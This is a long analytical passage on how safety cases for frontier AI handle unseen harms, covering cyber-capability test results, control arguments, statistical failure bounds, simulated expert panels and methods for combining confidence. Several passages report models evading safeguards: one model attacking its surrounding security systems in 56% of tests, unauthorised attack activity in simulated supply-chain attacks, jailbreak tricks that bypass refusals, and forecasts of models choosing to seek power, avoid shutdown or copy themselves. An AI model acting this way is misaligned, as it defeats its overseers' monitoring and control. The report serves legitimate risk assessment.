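When Goemans and colleagues published their template, they could write that no previous language model had led to novel cyberattacks and that it was speculative whether future ones would. Test results have since undermined the template's argument about conventional attacks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025. By April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved about 85% of the AI Security Institute's apprentice tasks and, with a larger computing budget, 73% of its expert tasks. The template's tests might use different tasks,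 but it would be hard to argue that a model with these results can't raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice.

Tests also become less useful to an inability argument as models approach full marks, because tasks that a model nearly always completes cannot show what it is unable to do. For example, AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in one of its test suites (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026).

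In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability, the first of its models to do so. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" against such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's published evidence mostly supports the first criterion. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. The later Zero Energy result bears more directly on the second criterion.

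The evidence from evaluators still has limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment, the model succeeded on 39% of challenges rated Hard but none of those rated Elite. In the Zero Energy test, AISI disabled the models' safeguards, and the models faced no human defenders. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). AISI nevertheless considers its findings a conservative estimate, "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

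A developer could therefore still make an inability argument for a weaker model, or for particular attacks that the leading models can't carry out. For the leading models as a whole, the broad claim in the template is no longer credible. Safety researchers expect to abandon inability arguments for other dangers too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case about AI systems that pursue unintended aims, and its inability argument is expected to be removed from any future version.

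OpenAI now relies on a control argument. It accepts that its model, Astra, could cause severe harm, but argues that safeguards will prevent it. The company says it must guard against malicious users and against unauthorised harmful actions by the model. It trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, uses other programs to detect misuse, and monitors the model's written reasoning and actions to stop unauthorised activity.

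The difficulty remains after this change because someone may find a new way around the safeguards. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure resistance to tricks that the testers knew or could devise. For other tricks, OpenAI has a team that investigates new discoveries around the clock, but this again relies on somebody noticing them. To accept the possibility that a trick will go unnoticed, assessors would have to estimate how often this will happen and what attackers will do with the model when it does.

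Assessors have also lost a reason to think that novel attacks are unlikely. When models failed at apprentice-level tasks, assessors could reasonably doubt that those models could invent an attack that experts had not found. That doubt was never a precise estimate, but it supported the template's treatment of novel attacks, even though the template did not include it as evidence. Some models have now devised new techniques in tests, so a developer needs another reason to claim that novel attacks are unlikely.

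Evidence about a model's behaviour can help, but it may not carry over from one kind of harm to another. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Later that month, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attack activity more often than OpenAI's earlier models in simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker compromises software or a supplier that the target depends on.

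## Can tests and operating records bound the chance of an unseen failure?

A developer who can no longer argue that a model is too weak to cause a novel harm might instead cite a long record without such harm. Statisticians can use that record to put an upper bound on the chance of a failure nobody has described, because they only need to count trials and failures. The bound holds only if the trials resemble real use in several ways, and for frontier AI they often don't.

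### The rule of three

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test sessions with an AI assistant before releasing it, and none ends in a serious failure (the assistant and its figures are invented). If each session has the same chance p of a serious failure, independently of the rest, the chance that n sessions all pass is (1 − p)^n. A high p would make a clean test unlikely. Setting the chance of a clean test to 5% gives the highest p that the result leaves reasonably open:

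(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three and call 3/n a 95% upper limit. For the assistant, the limit is 0.0003. If the true chance of failure were higher, fewer than one in twenty series of tests this long would have no failures.

At a million sessions a day, a chance of 0.0003 would mean 300 serious failures a day. The real number may be zero, but the test can't rule out 300. The developer would need 3 million clean sessions to lower the limit to one failure a day, and about 1.1 billion to lower it to one a year.

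### Failures seen only once

The same 10,000 sessions also produced some minor failures, which the developer sorted into types. Twelve of the types occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate uses this number to estimate the chance that the next session will show a type of failure that the test missed. If f₁ is the number of types seen once, the chance is roughly

f₁/n = 12/10,000 = 0.0012

This is because a failure in any one session would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999 sessions only if none of those showed the same type of failure. That is true of 12 of the 10,000 sessions, so about 12 in 10,000 future sessions should also show a new type.

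If type i occurs with probability pᵢ in each session, n sessions will miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n. The missed types therefore have an average total probability of Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n. The average value of f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, is only very slightly higher, at Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). The result of a single test can still be misleading, because a repeat could easily produce 8 or 16 types seen exactly once instead of 12.

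The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher machine. Turing's colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

On the assistant's first day with a million sessions, about 1,200 of them should have failures of types that the test missed. These failures would be of at least several types, since a single type common enough to cause all 1,200 would almost certainly have appeared in the test. The estimate is higher than the 300 from the rule of three because it includes minor failures.

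Both figures concern how often an unrecorded flaw would show up in use, not P(U), the chance that a safety argument fails in a way nobody has recorded. Assessors need to know that frequency as well as P(U) to judge the risk.

### Software testing as species discovery

Ecologists use the Good-Turing estimate to judge how much of a forest's wildlife a survey has missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes. Crashes are usually too rare to count, so Böhme treated each path that inputs took through the code as a species. He also counted a crash on a path as a separate species, so any undiscovered crash is an undiscovered species. The chance of a new crash therefore can't be higher than the chance of a new species, which testers can estimate even if they have never seen a crash.

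In one example, a fuzzing tool tested libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found no crashes, but 447 paths through the code had each been taken by exactly one input. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input will take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

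Böhme then fuzzed six programs ten times each for 100 hours. Repeated runs on the same program gave similar estimates of the chance of discovery. After 96 hours, the estimates for different programs differed by up to a factor of about 10,000, so the same amount of testing can justify very different degrees of confidence.

His estimates of the total number of paths were sometimes too low because a run had not yet reached a large part of the program. In one run on libjpeg-turbo, the number of paths found jumped from about 2,000 to 2,500 after about 65 hours. This can happen when a random input finally contains a value that the program checks for before it goes further.

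The estimates can also be far too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) compared them with the actual chance of finding a bug in four programs. The usual method overstated this chance by a factor of about 124 to 3,557, because most newly reached code is harmless and one input can reach many new pieces of code at once. In the paper's illustration, the hundredth input enters an unexplored region and raises the number of pieces reached only once from 4 to 1,021. The method divides this number by the 100 inputs and gives a probability of 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such piece, which gives 3 in 100. On the four programs, this reduced the overstatement to a factor of about 39 to 348. Overstating the risk is safer than understating it, but an error this large could make an acceptable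 system look unacceptable.

The usual estimates are too low when the fuzzer learns from its results. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and build on them, so their chance of finding a particular error rises over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that a tester who relied on the usual estimates might stop orders of magnitude too early. The paper proposed two kinds of correction. When Lee and Böhme tried one of them on eight programs, the estimates were still at least 100 times too low for all eight.

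*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the species approach as general, because it doesn't depend on a programming language or a way of generating tests. But developers who use it on an AI assistant must decide what counts as a species, because conversations have no built-in divisions like the paths in a program's code. If every distinct conversation is a species, all 10,000 occur once and the estimate is 1. If the only species are "passed" and "failed", and the test produced several of each, the estimate is zero. (Lee and Böhme avoid an estimate of zero by assuming one species was seen once, which here would give 0.0001.) The 12 types in the example therefore depend partly on how the developer chose to sort the failures.

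### Combining a clean record with earlier confidence

A clean test is more persuasive if assessors already had good reason to think that the system was free of serious faults. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, combines the two. Let c be the assessors' confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a serious failure, and let q be the chance of failure in each session if it does have one. The chance that n sessions will pass without a serious failure is

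c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^n

If c is 0.9, this never falls below 0.9, however large n is. Bloomfield and Rushby use this result to explain why aircraft certification works. A type of aircraft may make 100 million flights or more, but perhaps only 1,000 test flights before certification. So few test flights could not justify much confidence in the later flights without strong reasons to think the design is sound.

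Suppose the first r of the n sessions have now passed. The chance that the rest will pass too is

[c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^n] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^r]

Nobody knows q, so assessors would normally have to justify a probability for each value it might take. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that assessors can instead use the single value of q that gives the most pessimistic prediction. The prediction is then never too optimistic, provided that c is right. Bloomfield and Rushby report that it is well above its minimum if c exceeds 0.9 and r is more than a tenth of n.

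The assistant has passed 10,000 test sessions and will handle a million on its first day. The worst-case chance of getting through that day without a serious failure is 0.905 if c is 0.9, and 0.516 if c is 0.5. The test hardly changes the assessors' prior belief because it was so small compared with one day's use. A first day without a serious failure would help far more, raising the worst-case chance of a second such day to about 0.97 if c is 0.9, and 0.83 if c is 0.5.

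Aircraft regulators can build up confidence in this way. At first they need only enough confidence for a small fleet over a short period. A clean record from that fleet then supports a larger one for the next period. An assistant that starts with a million sessions a day has no comparable early stage.

The method also needs a value for c, which unknown harms make hard to justify. In the drone example, the recorded doubts added up to at most 0.015, so the developers could claim a c of at least 0.985. But if P(U) was 0.1, they could claim only 0.885, which is below the 0.9 that the method needs. They would have to know how likely unknown faults were before they could use it. For a broad claim about a frontier model, c may be close to zero. Some tricks still worked on OpenAI's Astra in the company's own tests, so it has faults of some kind.

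Bishop and Bloomfield developed a different worst-case calculation for systems that do contain faults. A common fault will probably show up in testing, where developers can fix it, and a rare fault seldom causes failures. A fault with probability p per session adds p(1 − p)^n on average to the failure rate after n sessions, and this is largest when p is about 1/n. If the system started with N faults, its expected failure rate is at most about N/(2.718n). For 100 faults and 10,000 sessions, the limit is 0.0037 failures per session. It holds whatever the faults are, but assessors have to estimate N, which they have little basis for doing if the system is new.

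### Very low failure rates

Guidance for aircraft certification sets a target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to demonstrate this. Testing around the clock would take about 340,000 years with one aircraft, or about 340 years with a thousand.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that measuring the reliability of life-critical software would take an infeasible amount of testing. They also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure rates. The multiplication assumes that the versions fail independently, and confirming this would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

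Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. If engineers initially consider every failure rate equally likely and then observe t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence, such as good development practice or mathematical proof, could close so large a gap.

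Bloomfield and Rushby accept that no credible values for c and q would demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. They instead try to show that no catastrophic failure is likely during the life of the aircraft type.

AI developers run into this problem at less demanding targets because people use their systems so much. If an assistant handles a million sessions a day, one failure per billion sessions is one failure every 1,000 days on average. To demonstrate even that rate, its developer would need 3 billion sessions without a failure, which would take more than eight years.

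### Forecasting rare model behaviours

A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so developers can estimate how likely a test request is to cause a failure, rather than record only a pass or a fail. A request that the model refuses 99 times in 100 has a 1% chance of being answered, even if the tester's only attempt is refused. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict failures in much larger samples of requests.

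They rank the requests by their chance of producing a particular behaviour and track how the highest chances grow as more requests are sampled. The negative logarithm of the highest chance tends to fall by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the request most likely to produce the behaviour does so one time in 10,000 in a sample of 100 requests, and one time in 100 in a sample of 1,000. The negative natural logarithm has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. If it keeps halving, the highest chance will be one in ten among 10,000 requests and nearly one in three among 100,000. A developer could forecast these chances from a test in which no request had yet produced the behaviour.

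Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest chance of success among 90,000 requests, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. For speed, most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence, although it could give the same dangerous information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time.

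They also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere when given one of 100,000 sets of instructions for its job. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. But the model chose between two written options, and it might behave differently in an open-ended task.

All these forecasts were for behaviours the researchers had named beforehand. To use the method, a developer must be able to tell whether each output shows the behaviour. If the developer chose a broad category, such as "anything a reviewer would call harmful", the forecast would include harms that nobody had described in advance, but not harms the reviewer didn't recognise.

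The forecasts also reached at most 1,000 times the size of the test. That is enough to go from 10,000 sessions to a million, but a year of the assistant's use would be 36,500 times the size of its test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales but could not check this because it would have required millions or billions of requests.

### Do the assumptions hold for frontier AI?

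These methods assume that test sessions are a fair sample of real ones. If people use the assistant for something the tests left out, the results don't apply to that use. If that use makes up 1% of real sessions, then in the worst case all of those sessions fail, and the limit rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0103, or 10,300 serious failures a day. Developers can make the tests more representative by sampling sessions from a trial release, but Jones and colleagues note that this doesn't account for later changes in how people use a model.

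Repeated tests may also be less independent than they look. If the developer wrote 100 prompts and made 100 small variations of each, and all variations of a prompt lead to the same outcome, the 10,000 sessions provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, and the limit is 0.03. Developers can partly correct this by writing more varied tests, but users also copy from one another. Once somebody publishes a trick that works, thousands of people may try it on the same day, so a long period without failures is weak evidence about the next week.

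The limit also depends on recognising failures when they happen. If reviewers notice only a fraction d of serious failures, the limit becomes 3/(d × n), so it doubles if they miss half. In Bloomfield and Rushby's model of software testing, a faulty system passes its tests 33% of the time, partly because the test oracle, which judges the results, is poor. Checking first that the specification is testable lowers this to 13%. The figures are invented, but they show how much the value of a clean test can depend on how well its results are judged.

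If the harm is novel, d may be zero, and then there is no upper limit on the chance of an unseen failure. Tests for toxicity and flammability, however many, would not have revealed that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer. Counting new behaviours instead of failures helps a little, since reviewers can notice that something is new without knowing that it is dangerous. But this works only for behaviour that appears in the record, which excludes damage that builds up slowly outside the session.

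Estimates of this kind also assume that nobody is searching for the gap, which is false when there are attackers. At a million sessions a day, a flaw that affects one random session in a billion would cause a failure about every 1,000 days, but someone who finds it can trigger it every day. The work on fuzzers that learn suggests how badly ordinary estimates can fail when the search is adaptive, and a human attacker can also use knowledge from outside the test. Jones and colleagues left adaptive attackers out of their experiments. For the novel cyberattacks that Barrett and colleagues considered, this is probably the most damaging of the five broken assumptions, because cyberattackers are always searching for gaps.

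Finally, the system must stay the same. If the developer updates the assistant, the 10,000 sessions tested the earlier version, which raises the same doubt as the old checks of the test oracle in the first section. New tools, permissions or safeguards can raise this doubt too, even if the model doesn't change.

### Frequency and severity

Even if every assumption held, the assessors would not know how bad an unseen failure might be. The Good-Turing estimate would be 0.0012 whether the missed types were all spelling mistakes or included one that could shut down a payment system. The most severe harms are often rare, so they may add almost nothing to an estimate of frequency even when they account for most of the expected loss.

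Statisticians can sometimes also forecast the size of an event. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies extreme value theory to tests that compare a program's behaviour on similar inputs, and estimates the risk of a larger difference than any seen so far. This works when testers can measure the quantity and its larger values come from the same process as the smaller ones. If the assistant sometimes pays customers too large a refund, past overpayments may help predict the biggest one next year, but they don't help predict the cost of a cyberattack.

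A limit on frequency is most useful when assessors already have a limit on loss. Under the 0.0003 limit, the assistant could still cause up to 109,500 serious failures a year. If the threshold of concern is $1 million a year, the developer would have to show that the average loss per failure is well below $9.

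## Can experts, or the record of missed hazards, supply a probability?

When tests can't show how likely a harm is, assessors can ask experts to estimate it. They can also look up how often assessments of other systems missed a hazard, and add an allowance for that. Both methods can produce a number for harms nobody has described, but the number is only as reliable as the record behind it.

### A panel of simulated experts

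In the Delphi method, experts estimate a probability separately, read a summary of each other's answers, and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues tried this with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, partly because a panel of models is easier to rerun than a panel of people. They gave the copies 40 professional roles, such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst, so ten roles appeared twice. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final estimate was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had varied less between rounds.

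As a check, the panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions were posted after December 1, 2023, and their answers were known by the time of the study. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have included the answers. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to the share of events that happened, even though some of the Metaculus forecasts drew on more than six months of extra news.

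The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters from the cyberattack template would survive investigation. The spread is the standard deviation over ten runs of the whole procedure.

| Defeater | Estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Developers have incentives not to shut systems down | 67% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
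| Evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks | 66% | 4 points |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Developers have limited sight of model enhancements | 62% | 7 points |
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

Barrett and colleagues propose using such estimates, along with the effort each objection would take to resolve, to decide which objections to investigate first. Rough figures are good enough for that but not for assessing residual risk, because they give the chance that an objection is correct, not the chance that anyone will be harmed.

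The wording of the defeaters also makes their probabilities hard to interpret. Read literally, "serious attacks may stay undisclosed" is almost certainly true. The panel must have been answering a narrower question when it gave 69%, perhaps about how many attacks stay undisclosed or for how long, but nobody specified which. A Metaculus question, by contrast, has to state what would count as a yes.

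### Agreement and accuracy

The small spread between runs, which Barrett and colleagues treat as a strength of the panel, shows that other people could reproduce the estimates. But fifty copies of one model can give similar estimates because they share a mistake.

Suppose that each expert's error has a standard deviation σ of 20 percentage points, and that the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ. The average of n experts then has an error of

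σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the experts err independently, the correlation between their errors (ρ) is zero, and the average of 50 estimates has an error of only 2.8 points. If ρ is 0.8, the error is 17.9 points, hardly better than asking one expert. A high correlation is likely when every expert is the same model given a different job title. Running the panel ten times can't reveal the shared error, because it recurs in every run.

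The procedure also creates some of the agreement it measures, because the copies see each other's answers before they revise, and the panel stops once the answers are close enough. The weighting rewards consistency, so a copy that repeats a wrong answer in every round counts for more than one that corrects itself. Disagreement may still be a useful warning. On the Metaculus questions, the panel tended to disagree more when it was wrong, although the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

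Good calibration can also hide a lack of knowledge. If 40 of the 100 questions resolved as yes, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without indicating which events were more likely. The panel's answers were less extreme than those on Metaculus, so its better calibration may partly reflect caution.

Resolved questions have a larger problem as a check on estimates about novel harms. Somebody had to describe each event before Metaculus could ask about it, so the check leaves out events that nobody had thought of. It also contains too few rare events. If 100 independent events each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, there is about a 90% chance that none of them will happen. If none did, a forecaster who said 1 in 1,000 and one who said 1 in 100,000 would have almost identical scores.

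### Forecasts about AI since 2025

GPT-4o-mini is no longer a fair test of what models can do. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best model in its ForecastBench comparison had a Brier score of 0.101, while a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, scored 0.081. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Models may soon match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, if they have not already.

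Human forecasts about AI itself have a less reassuring record. In 2022 the institute asked superforecasters and specialists how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave 2.3% on average and the specialists 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. People had described this event precisely three years ahead, in a field with published test results.

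A second study by the institute in 2025 was closer to a safety assessor's task. Biosecurity experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected AI to reach that level no earlier than 2030, but tests showed that an OpenAI model had already done so.

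The experts estimated that the risk would rise fivefold if a certain condition were met. They thought this was years away, but it had already been met. Their estimates were still useful, because anyone who learned the test result could switch from the lower estimate to the higher one. But this worked because the study had named the harm and the capability that would make it more likely. An expert asked about attacks that no one has described has no such condition to update on.

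### Combining the estimates

Even if assessors have a credible number for each claim, they still have to combine the numbers. Barrett and colleagues did this for the claim that a developer could take an AI system offline within seven days of a novel attack. That claim depends on detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the system down. Given the evidence for each step, they assumed confidence of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 respectively.

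Each step also has a side-claim stating a condition the step depends on, such as that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. Confidence in these three side-claims was 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. Confidence in a fourth side-claim, that the steps follow each other without delay, was 0.8. All seven figures were illustrative.

Multiplying them gives

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

The alternative is to add the doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence:

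0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5

Subtracting this from 1 gives a negative number, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero. The method gives a lower limit on confidence, so a result of zero means only that these figures don't establish a limit above zero.

To reach 95% overall, the seven components would need about 99.3% confidence each by either method, since 0.95^(1/7) is 0.9927 and 1 − 0.05/7 is 0.9929. Seven components are only a small fragment of a safety case, and with 70, each would need more than 99.9%. These methods also give more thorough arguments lower totals, because writing down another uncertain assumption reduces the total even if the argument depended on it all along.

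Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this criticism, and in their December 2025 report they choose the calculation according to how the claims are related. In Barrett and colleagues' example, each step depends on the ones before it. Revision starts only after detection, and shutdown only after the revised case fails. If the estimate for each step already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, multiplying the estimates is exactly right. Bloomfield and Rushby get 21.8%, and allowing for the fourth side-claim brings the figure back to 17%. The result is low because of the estimates, so a better way of combining them doesn't fix the argument. Someone still has to judge how confident to be that monitoring will detect an attack nobody has seen.

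Bloomfield and Rushby's new method helps more when several kinds of evidence support the same claim. If testing leaves a 5% doubt about a claim and an independent analysis leaves 10%, the chance that both are wrong is 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. The method then multiplies this by confidence in the side-claim that the two really are independent. If that is 90%, the result is about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. A second source of evidence should not lower confidence merely because it might repeat the first. If the side-claim concerns only independence, a better calculation would use 95% for the case where they are not independent, which gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

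### Can anyone trust a number for confidence?

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine techniques. Two of the other three had no example they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was not well suited to variation.

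In one counterexample, Graydon and Holloway examined an argument that a system was safe because its developers had dealt with every hazard on a list. With 85% confidence that the list was complete, confidence in safety was 89.5%. When they cut confidence in the list's completeness to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. A decision-maker who saw just the final figure would not have known that the developers had almost no reason to believe they had found all the hazards.

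Other techniques averaged over claims, so a weak claim could have little effect on the result if there were many strong ones. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If developers split the strong claim into ten parts and give each 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although they have learned nothing about the system.

Graydon and Holloway were just as concerned about the lack of evidence that the techniques work. One technique's proposers had tested it on 31 master's students. Its results differed from the students' own judgements by between 0.66 and 1.10 steps on a five-step scale, but the students' judgements changed by nearly as much when they judged the same argument twice. Another group of proposers surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that their technique would make assessments more accurate. None of the experts had data on whether it did, so the survey shows only what they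 expected.

Practitioners are also sceptical of quantitative methods. Of the 19 interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 13 had a negative view of them and only one had a positive view. That person had used Bayesian networks, which model how claims depend on one another, and had found that experts could usefully supply the probabilities.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples arise because the techniques use one calculation to measure both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first check soundness and resolve the defeaters. They would reject a hazard list in which they had only 0.01% confidence before calculating anything. If they went ahead anyway, the method would multiply by that figure, reducing confidence in safety to 0.009%.

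This deals with the counterexamples, but it relies more heavily on the earlier judgement that the list is complete, which is the judgement in dispute for novel harms. The reply also contains reasoning and worked examples but no test of whether assessors make better decisions when they use the method. Graydon and Holloway's main complaint therefore still stands.

Refusing to use numbers also has drawbacks. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, which failed partly because people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' worries about rubber seals in cold weather. They regard numbers as a supplement to the logical assessment, and in an earlier report they recommend using them mainly for less critical systems and for residual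 doubts. However, assessors have the least basis for a number when those doubts concern novel harms.

### NASA's margin for missed risks

Assessors who can't list the missing hazards might still know how much risk such hazards have added in the past. NASA uses this approach for spacecraft, and its *System Safety Handbook* (2011) recommends a margin between the calculated risk and the highest tolerable risk to cover what it calls unknown and underappreciated risks.

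Suppose the highest tolerable chance of losing a crew is 1 in 100 per flight, and missed risks typically add twice the calculated risk (both figures are invented). The true risk is then three times the calculated risk, so the designers must bring the calculated risk down to 1 in 300.

The size of the margin has to come from history. Allan Benjamin, Homayoon Dezfuli and Chris Everett proposed guidelines in 2016, based on about 60 years of experience with spacecraft, nuclear reactors, aircraft and human error. The space shuttle shows how far early estimates can fall short of the risk. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, engineers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. Years later, NASA analysts used everything the programme had learned to reconstruct the risk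 of the earliest flights, and put it at about 1 in 10. By that estimate, the engineers had understated the risk by a factor of about 10 and the managers by a factor of about 10,000. By the end of the programme, after many repairs and changes, the analysts' estimate was about 1 in 90, and two of the 135 flights had ended in the loss of a shuttle.

Both shuttle losses came from known hazards. Engineers had seen seal damage on flights before the Challenger accident, and foam had struck other shuttles before it destroyed Columbia in 2003. NASA's category includes underappreciated risks for this reason. A margin based on the shuttle therefore mostly measures how badly people misjudged hazards they had already noticed, and may be a poor guide to hazards they have not noticed.

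This kind of margin also needs a nonzero calculated risk to multiply. Under the inability argument for cyberattacks, the system poses no risk of novel attacks, so multiplying that risk by ten still gives zero. An assessor would have to add a fixed amount instead, and the ratios provide no basis for choosing that amount.

### Completeness in nuclear risk assessment

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is more reluctant to quantify unknown risks. NUREG-1855, its guidance on uncertainty in reactor risk assessments, distinguishes uncertainty about a model's values and assumptions from completeness uncertainty, which concerns what the model leaves out.

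An analyst may deliberately leave out fires or earthquakes because a full analysis would take too long, and can then use a simpler calculation to show that they could not change the decision. Other contributors to risk are missing because nobody has recognised them. The commission accepts that analysis can't deal with these, and relies on safety margins and defence in depth, which means several layers of protection that don't all depend on the same analysis.

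If an AI developer has left out attacks on hospitals to save time, it can go back and estimate the risk from them, but this would not reduce the doubt about mechanisms of harm that nobody has thought of.

### How many hazards do analysts miss?

Researchers can get some idea of what one hazard analysis misses by comparing it with another. Henry Potts and colleagues did this in 2014 at a clinic for patients taking drugs that prevent blood clots. Two workshops on the same day used different formal methods. One found 61 risks and the other 72, and each found fewer than half of the risks on the other's list. Neither list overlapped much with the risks that staff interviews and investigations of past incidents had revealed.

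Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of an animal population, and the same calculation works here. Suppose that the workshops had 30 risks in common, about the most that the result allows. The second workshop then found 30 of the first one's 61, or 49%. If it found the same share of all the risks, its 72 are 49% of the total, which comes to

61 × 72 / 30 ≈ 146

Together the two workshops listed 103 different risks, so both would have missed about 43. If the two lists had shared only 20 risks, the estimate of missed risks would be about 107.

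The calculation assumes that the workshops searched independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. Obvious risks turn up on both lists, which makes the estimate of missed risks too low. But the workshops may have drawn the boundaries of the problem differently, and Potts and colleagues found that this had a considerable influence on the results. Two lists with different boundaries will overlap little even if each is nearly complete, so the estimate may instead be too high.

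AI developers could ask two separate teams to search for ways a system might cause harm, then compare their lists. A small overlap would be good evidence that neither list was complete, but a large one would be less informative, because both teams might have the same training and blind spots. For example, two teams of refrigeration engineers in 1930 could both have missed the effect of CFCs on the ozone layer. Using the overlap to estimate the total number of hazards also wouldn't show how severe they are, or whether any could kill someone.

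### When the argument itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out a more general allowance in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the expert's argument is correct. The theory behind it may be false, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A is the event that the argument is sound, then

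P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose that a calculation puts the risk at one in a million, that the argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and that the chance of harm is 1% if it is flawed. The overall risk is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Even if the developers reduced the calculated risk to zero, the total would fall only from 1.1 to 1 in 100,000. They would do better to have somebody else check the argument.

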